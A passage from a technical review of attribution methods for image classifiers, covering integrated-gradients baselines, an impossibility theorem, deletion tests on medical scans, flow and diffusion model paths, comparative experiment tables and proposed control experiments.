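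An example with one feature shows why. Completeness requires the feature's attribution to be f(x) − f(x′). Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare f = x with f = 3x − 2x². Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the attribution is 1 in both cases. But their slopes at the input are 1 and −1, so a small increase in the feature would raise the first score and lower the second.

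The theorem extends this to many features. It covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and that, when features don't interact, gives each feature the attribution it would get alone. IG and the usual Shapley values qualify. Suppose someone wants to use the attributions to decide between two possible behaviours of the classifier near the input, such as "rising" and "falling". Call the rule's worst-case success rates on the two kinds of classifier its specificity and sensitivity. Then

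specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves a total of 1. The proof takes two classifiers with any local behaviours near the input and changes them further away, towards the baseline, until their attributions match.

This is a worst case over all classifiers that a flexible network could represent, and explanations might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well explanations predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. IG generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with all zeros, which here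 meant the average of the data.

The theorem does not fully apply to counterfactual baselines, because it assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of small changes the user asks about. If a pixel's baseline value differs from its actual value but falls within that range, the attribution can carry information about how the classifier behaves there. But a pixel that the counterfactual leaves unchanged gets zero attribution whatever the classifier, so a zero outside the tumour doesn't mean that the classifier ignores the rest of the brain.

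Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the classifier directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a ten-pixel watermark matters. Assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change, that many runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which changing the watermark by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. With a counterfactual image, some questions take far fewer runs. One can paste the healthy version of a suspicious region into the patient's scan and run the classifier once, although the seam may affect the result.

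*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) later gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it orders every feature. Two equally accurate classifiers might rely on different copies of the same information. One ranking for both is unfaithful to at least one of them, and separate rankings change whenever someone retrains the classifier. This conflict matters for images because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and a better baseline can't remove it.

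### Deletion tests on medical scans

Geiger and colleagues ran two kinds of deletion test on their three medical datasets. One removes the highest-ranked pixels, and the other removes larger and larger squares around the attribution map's centre of mass. They filled the removed areas with the scan's mean value, the midpoint between its smallest and largest values, or the average of all healthy training scans at each pixel. The results varied with the filling, and they found no good reason to trust one filling over another.

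They also added a reference map, made by taking the map from a black baseline and setting every attribution outside the doctors' outline to zero. By medical standards, it therefore contained no false attributions. If the deletion tests rewarded medically sensible maps, this one should have been among the best, but it was not consistently among the best on any dataset, particularly when the highest-ranked pixels were removed. They suggest that the classifier may use information outside the outline or that the filled images may confuse it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so they set the deletion tests aside and relied on localisation.

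That is reasonable for judging whether a map is useful to a doctor, but it does not establish whether the map is faithful to the classifier. If the classifier uses information outside the outline, the reference map deserves its low score on the deletion test, and the localisation scores penalise correct maps. The reference map may also score poorly simply because it gives every pixel outside the outline the same value. Once a test has removed the pixels inside a small lesion, the map provides no order for removing the rest.

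The scans with implanted tumours can help explain why the reference map might do badly on real scans. The implant is the only systematic difference between the two classes, so a classifier has little else to learn from. If the map did well on those scans but badly on real ones, it would be more likely that the classifier was using other regions of the real scans. If the map did badly on both, the filling would be the more likely cause.

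### Separating the baseline from the path

Most evidence for generative methods comes from comparisons with IG from a black image, which often change the baseline and the path together. Kavak and Wachinger separate the two by writing every path as a straight line plus a detour:

point at position t = (1 − t)x′ + t·x + ξₜ, with ξ₀ = ξ₁ = 0

The detour ξ is zero for ordinary IG. Choosing the baseline x′ means choosing a pool of possible baselines and a way to match them with inputs. One can change the pool, the matching or the detour independently.

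#### Optimal transport leads back to straight lines

The main target is a family of attribution methods based on diffusion and flow models. A flow model learns a velocity for every point in image space, so that an image of pure noise moves along a curve and becomes a photograph. Running the model backwards from a photograph gives a matching noise image. The attribution method uses that noise image as the baseline and the curve as the path.

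*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* justifies such paths with optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here the cost is the average squared speed. Let d = x − x′ be the total movement. The squared speed along a path is

∫₀¹ ‖d + ξ′ₜ‖² dt = ‖d‖² + ∫₀¹ ‖ξ′ₜ‖² dt

where ξ′ₜ is the speed of the detour. The cross term vanishes because the detour starts and ends at zero. Any detour therefore adds to the cost, and the cheapest path is the straight line at constant speed. Exact optimal transport also decides which noise image belongs to which photograph, but once it has done so, the attribution is just IG from that noise image.

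A path's energy, the integral of its squared speed, isn't a good guide to faithfulness. If a point moves along a straight line with steadily increasing speed instead of constant speed, so that it has covered t² of the distance at time t, the energy rises by a third but the attributions don't change.

Real flow models only approximate optimal transport, so their paths do curve. Whether the curves help is a question for experiments, and Kavak and Wachinger find the published ones unconvincing. They examine two other methods:

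- Denoising Diffusion Path, by Lei and colleagues, averages gradients along a path without multiplying them by the pixels' movement. For f(x) = x, a baseline of 0 and an input of ½, its published algorithm returns 1 when the output has risen by only ½. The path also isn't guaranteed to end at the input.
- Diffusion Integrated Gradients, by Kim, Lee and Choi, trains a network to predict the difference between insertion and deletion scores and uses it to steer the path. The method therefore trains on nearly the same quantity that later judges it. Yet turning the steering off preserves 96% to 99% of the best DiffID score. Averaging over more paths helps much more.

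#### Four experiments

Kavak and Wachinger ran their own comparison on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, 1,480 of pets and 1,020 of flowers. They tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer on each set, giving six combinations of data and classifier. They used nine measures: the deletion and insertion scores, three that compare the sizes of the attributions with the actual changes in output, three of localisation, and one of how similar the maps for two different classes are. The flower photographs have no annotated outlines, so localisation was measured for only four combinations.

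The researchers started with one flow model and one diffusion model and removed parts of each method in stages. First they straightened each path but kept its endpoints. Then they shuffled the noise baselines among the photographs. Next they dropped the generator and drew one image of Gaussian noise as the baseline. Finally, they compared two ways of averaging without a generator: over straight lines from 16 noise images, and over 16 randomly varied paths from a single noise image.

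The table shows average scores on five of the nine measures. Correlation measures how closely the attributions of random groups of pixels match the drop in output when those pixels are replaced. Pointing is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the outline.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher) | Correlation (higher) | Pointing (higher) | Similarity between classes (lower) |
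|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow model, original path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
| Flow model, straightened | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.068 | 0.794 | 0.546 |
| Flow model, straightened and shuffled | 0.125 | 0.342 | 0.068 | 0.796 | 0.529 |
| Diffusion model, original path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.613 |
| Diffusion model, straightened | 0.137 | 0.334 | 0.067 | 0.756 | 0.572 |
| Diffusion model, straightened and shuffled | 0.127 | 0.342 | 0.066 | 0.776 | 0.549 |
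| One noise image | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
| One noise image, 16 random paths | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 | 0.843 | 0.545 |
| 16 noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

They also tested each change separately for every measure and combination, which gives 48 tests per row below:

| Change | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straighten the flow model's path | 10 | 25 | 13 |
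| Straighten the diffusion model's path | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Shuffle the flow model's baselines | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Shuffle the diffusion model's baselines | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| Replace the flow method with one noise image | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| Replace the diffusion method with one noise image | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Average over 16 noise images instead of 16 paths | 40 | 7 | 1 |

The evidence against the diffusion model's curved path is strong. The evidence against the flow model's is more mixed, because straightening it made more results worse than better. Six of the 13 results that got worse came from one measure, the rank correlation between attributions and output changes, on which the curved path did better for every dataset and classifier. Finding "no clear difference" also doesn't prove that two methods are equally good. But someone who trains or runs a large generator would expect a clear gain, and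 neither the curved paths nor the matching provides one.

Averaging over 16 noise images came first on all but two measures, where it came second. It also used 16 times as many gradients as a single path, so part of its lead over the single-path methods comes from the extra computation. The fairest comparison is with the 16 random paths, which used the same number of gradients. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that path design is overrated, but the random paths also did rather well. Going from one noise image with one path to 16 noise images raises DiffID from 0.22 to 0.37, and 16 random paths from one noise image achieve about two thirds of that gain. Much of the benefit seems to come from averaging, whether over noise images or over paths.

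The colour used to replace missing pixels may have helped the noise baselines. The deletion and insertion tests fill those pixels with the dataset's average colour, which for ImageNet is slightly darker than mid-grey. Kavak and Wachinger chose this colour so that it wouldn't match the black baseline. But the noise images average out to mid-grey, and for a linear classifier, averaging IG over them is the same as using a mid-grey baseline. By the rule for linear classifiers above, that is close to the best possible baseline for these tests. Repeating them with a blurred or interpolated filling would show how much the colour matters. It can't be the whole explanation, because averaged noise also did well on localisation and on telling classes apart, which need no filling.

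Even the best method has a correlation of only 0.21 with the actual changes in output, so the evidence for how the methods rank is clearer than the evidence that any of them is faithful.

#### What the experiments leave out

The generated paths in this study start from noise rather than from a realistic baseline made by the generator, so the results concern generated paths and the matching of noise to photographs. Kavak and Wachinger didn't test any VAE method, and they say that latent paths such as those of Manifold IG and of Kim and colleagues still need to be tested in the same way. Kim and colleagues' results, in which unguided latent paths mostly scored slightly below IG, suggest something similar. Kavak and Wachinger also didn't test counterfactuals such as a healthy version of a patient's scan, and they think generative models may still be valuable for those.

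### Why noise does well on photographs and badly on scans

A noise baseline localised poorly on medical scans. In Geiger and colleagues' revised results, its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.09 on manometry, 0.07 on chest X-rays and 0.21 on brain scans, well below a VAE counterfactual's. Several differences between the two studies could explain why noise did much better on photographs.

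One difference is that Kavak and Wachinger's localisation scores depend on where the highest-ranked pixels fall, while the share of attribution outside the outline depends on every pixel, however faint. Suppose the pixels inside an outline get an average attribution of 10 and all the others get 1. The highest-ranked pixels are then likely to fall inside, whatever the size of the outline. But the share outside is 13% for a large dog that covers 40% of a photograph and 83% for a small lesion that covers 2% of a scan, even though the two maps are equally good.

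Geiger and colleagues also used only one noise image per scan, which leaves speckle all over the map. On photographs, using 16 noise images instead of one improved every measure. Geiger and colleagues drew each pixel value uniformly from the whole range, whereas Kavak and Wachinger clipped Gaussian noise to the valid range, which sets about a third of the values to the darkest or brightest possible. An obvious missing experiment is to average over several noise images on medical scans. This would need no training and could be compared with the average over 50 counterfactuals.

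The data probably matter as well. A dog differs from noise in almost every way that a dog classifier could use. A collapsed lung differs from a healthy one only in small details, and both differ enormously from noise. With a noise baseline, IG attributes the classifier's output to everything that makes the image look like a diseased lung, most of which healthy lungs share. Using a healthy counterfactual as the baseline removes these shared features. The two baselines therefore answer different questions, and a faithfulness score can't determine which question a user should ask.

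It may also explain why matching the baseline to the input seems to help on scans but not on photographs. A healthy version of a patient's scan has the same ribs and heart as the original, so these cancel out when the two are compared. A noise image that a flow model matches to a photograph shares no visible structure with it, so shuffling the baselines among photographs does little harm.

### How much of the attribution comes from the generator

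Only the pixels that the generator changed can receive attribution, so the better a baseline preserves the input, the more it determines the explanation.

Two good generators can give opposite explanations of the same decision. Suppose a classifier's log-odds for disease are 4 × fluid + 4 × shadow − 4, and a patient has both signs, each with a value of 1, so the log-odds are 4. One generator produces a neutral baseline by removing the fluid, and another does so by removing the shadow. Both baselines have log-odds of 0, so each explanation must account for a difference of 4. The first attributes all of it to the fluid and the second attributes all of it to the shadow. The classifier weights the two signs equally, but a reader could not tell this from either map alone.

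Geiger and colleagues' VAE and diffusion model both did well on localisation, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on one type of generator. But two generators with similar average scores can still produce different maps for the same patient. Comparing maps scan by scan would show how much they differ, both between the two models and between versions of one model trained from different random starts.

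The following controls would help to separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's:

| Control | What stays the same | Result that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Use another generator, or retrain the same one | Input and classifier | The maps for one input differ greatly |
| Randomise the classifier's weights | Input and baseline | The map hardly changes |
| Shuffle the baselines among inputs | Pool of baselines and classifier | The scores stay the same or improve |
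| Use real images of the target class | Classifier and straight path | The real images do as well |
| Average over noise images | Classifier and number of gradients | The noise does as well |
| Show the raw difference x − x′ | Input and baseline | It looks the same as the map |

The randomisation test needs care when the baseline is generated. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* describes a common version of the test, which adds random noise to the network's layers and measures how much the maps change. Researchers can generate a new baseline with the randomised classifier, as in the GANMEX tests, or keep the old one, which isolates the effect of the gradients. If the old baseline differs from the input only in the lesion, they should compare the pattern of positive and negative values there, since the baseline alone determines where the attribution falls.

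Shuffling counterfactuals between patients and using real images as baselines both test whether the generator is worth using. On the medical datasets, random healthy scans did worse than counterfactuals, but those scans were both real and from a different person. Giving each patient another patient's counterfactual would change only the person shown.

Unlike these controls, a test with a known correct answer can show whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers can add a small stamp to some of the chest X-rays in a set, then train one classifier on labels that depend only on the stamp and another on labels that depend only on the disease. They can then explain both classifiers' decisions on a diseased, stamped X-ray, using a single baseline with neither the disease nor the stamp. Because the generator contributes the same baseline to both explanations, any difference between the maps must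 come from the classifiers. A faithful method should put the attribution on the stamp for the first classifier and on the lung for the second.
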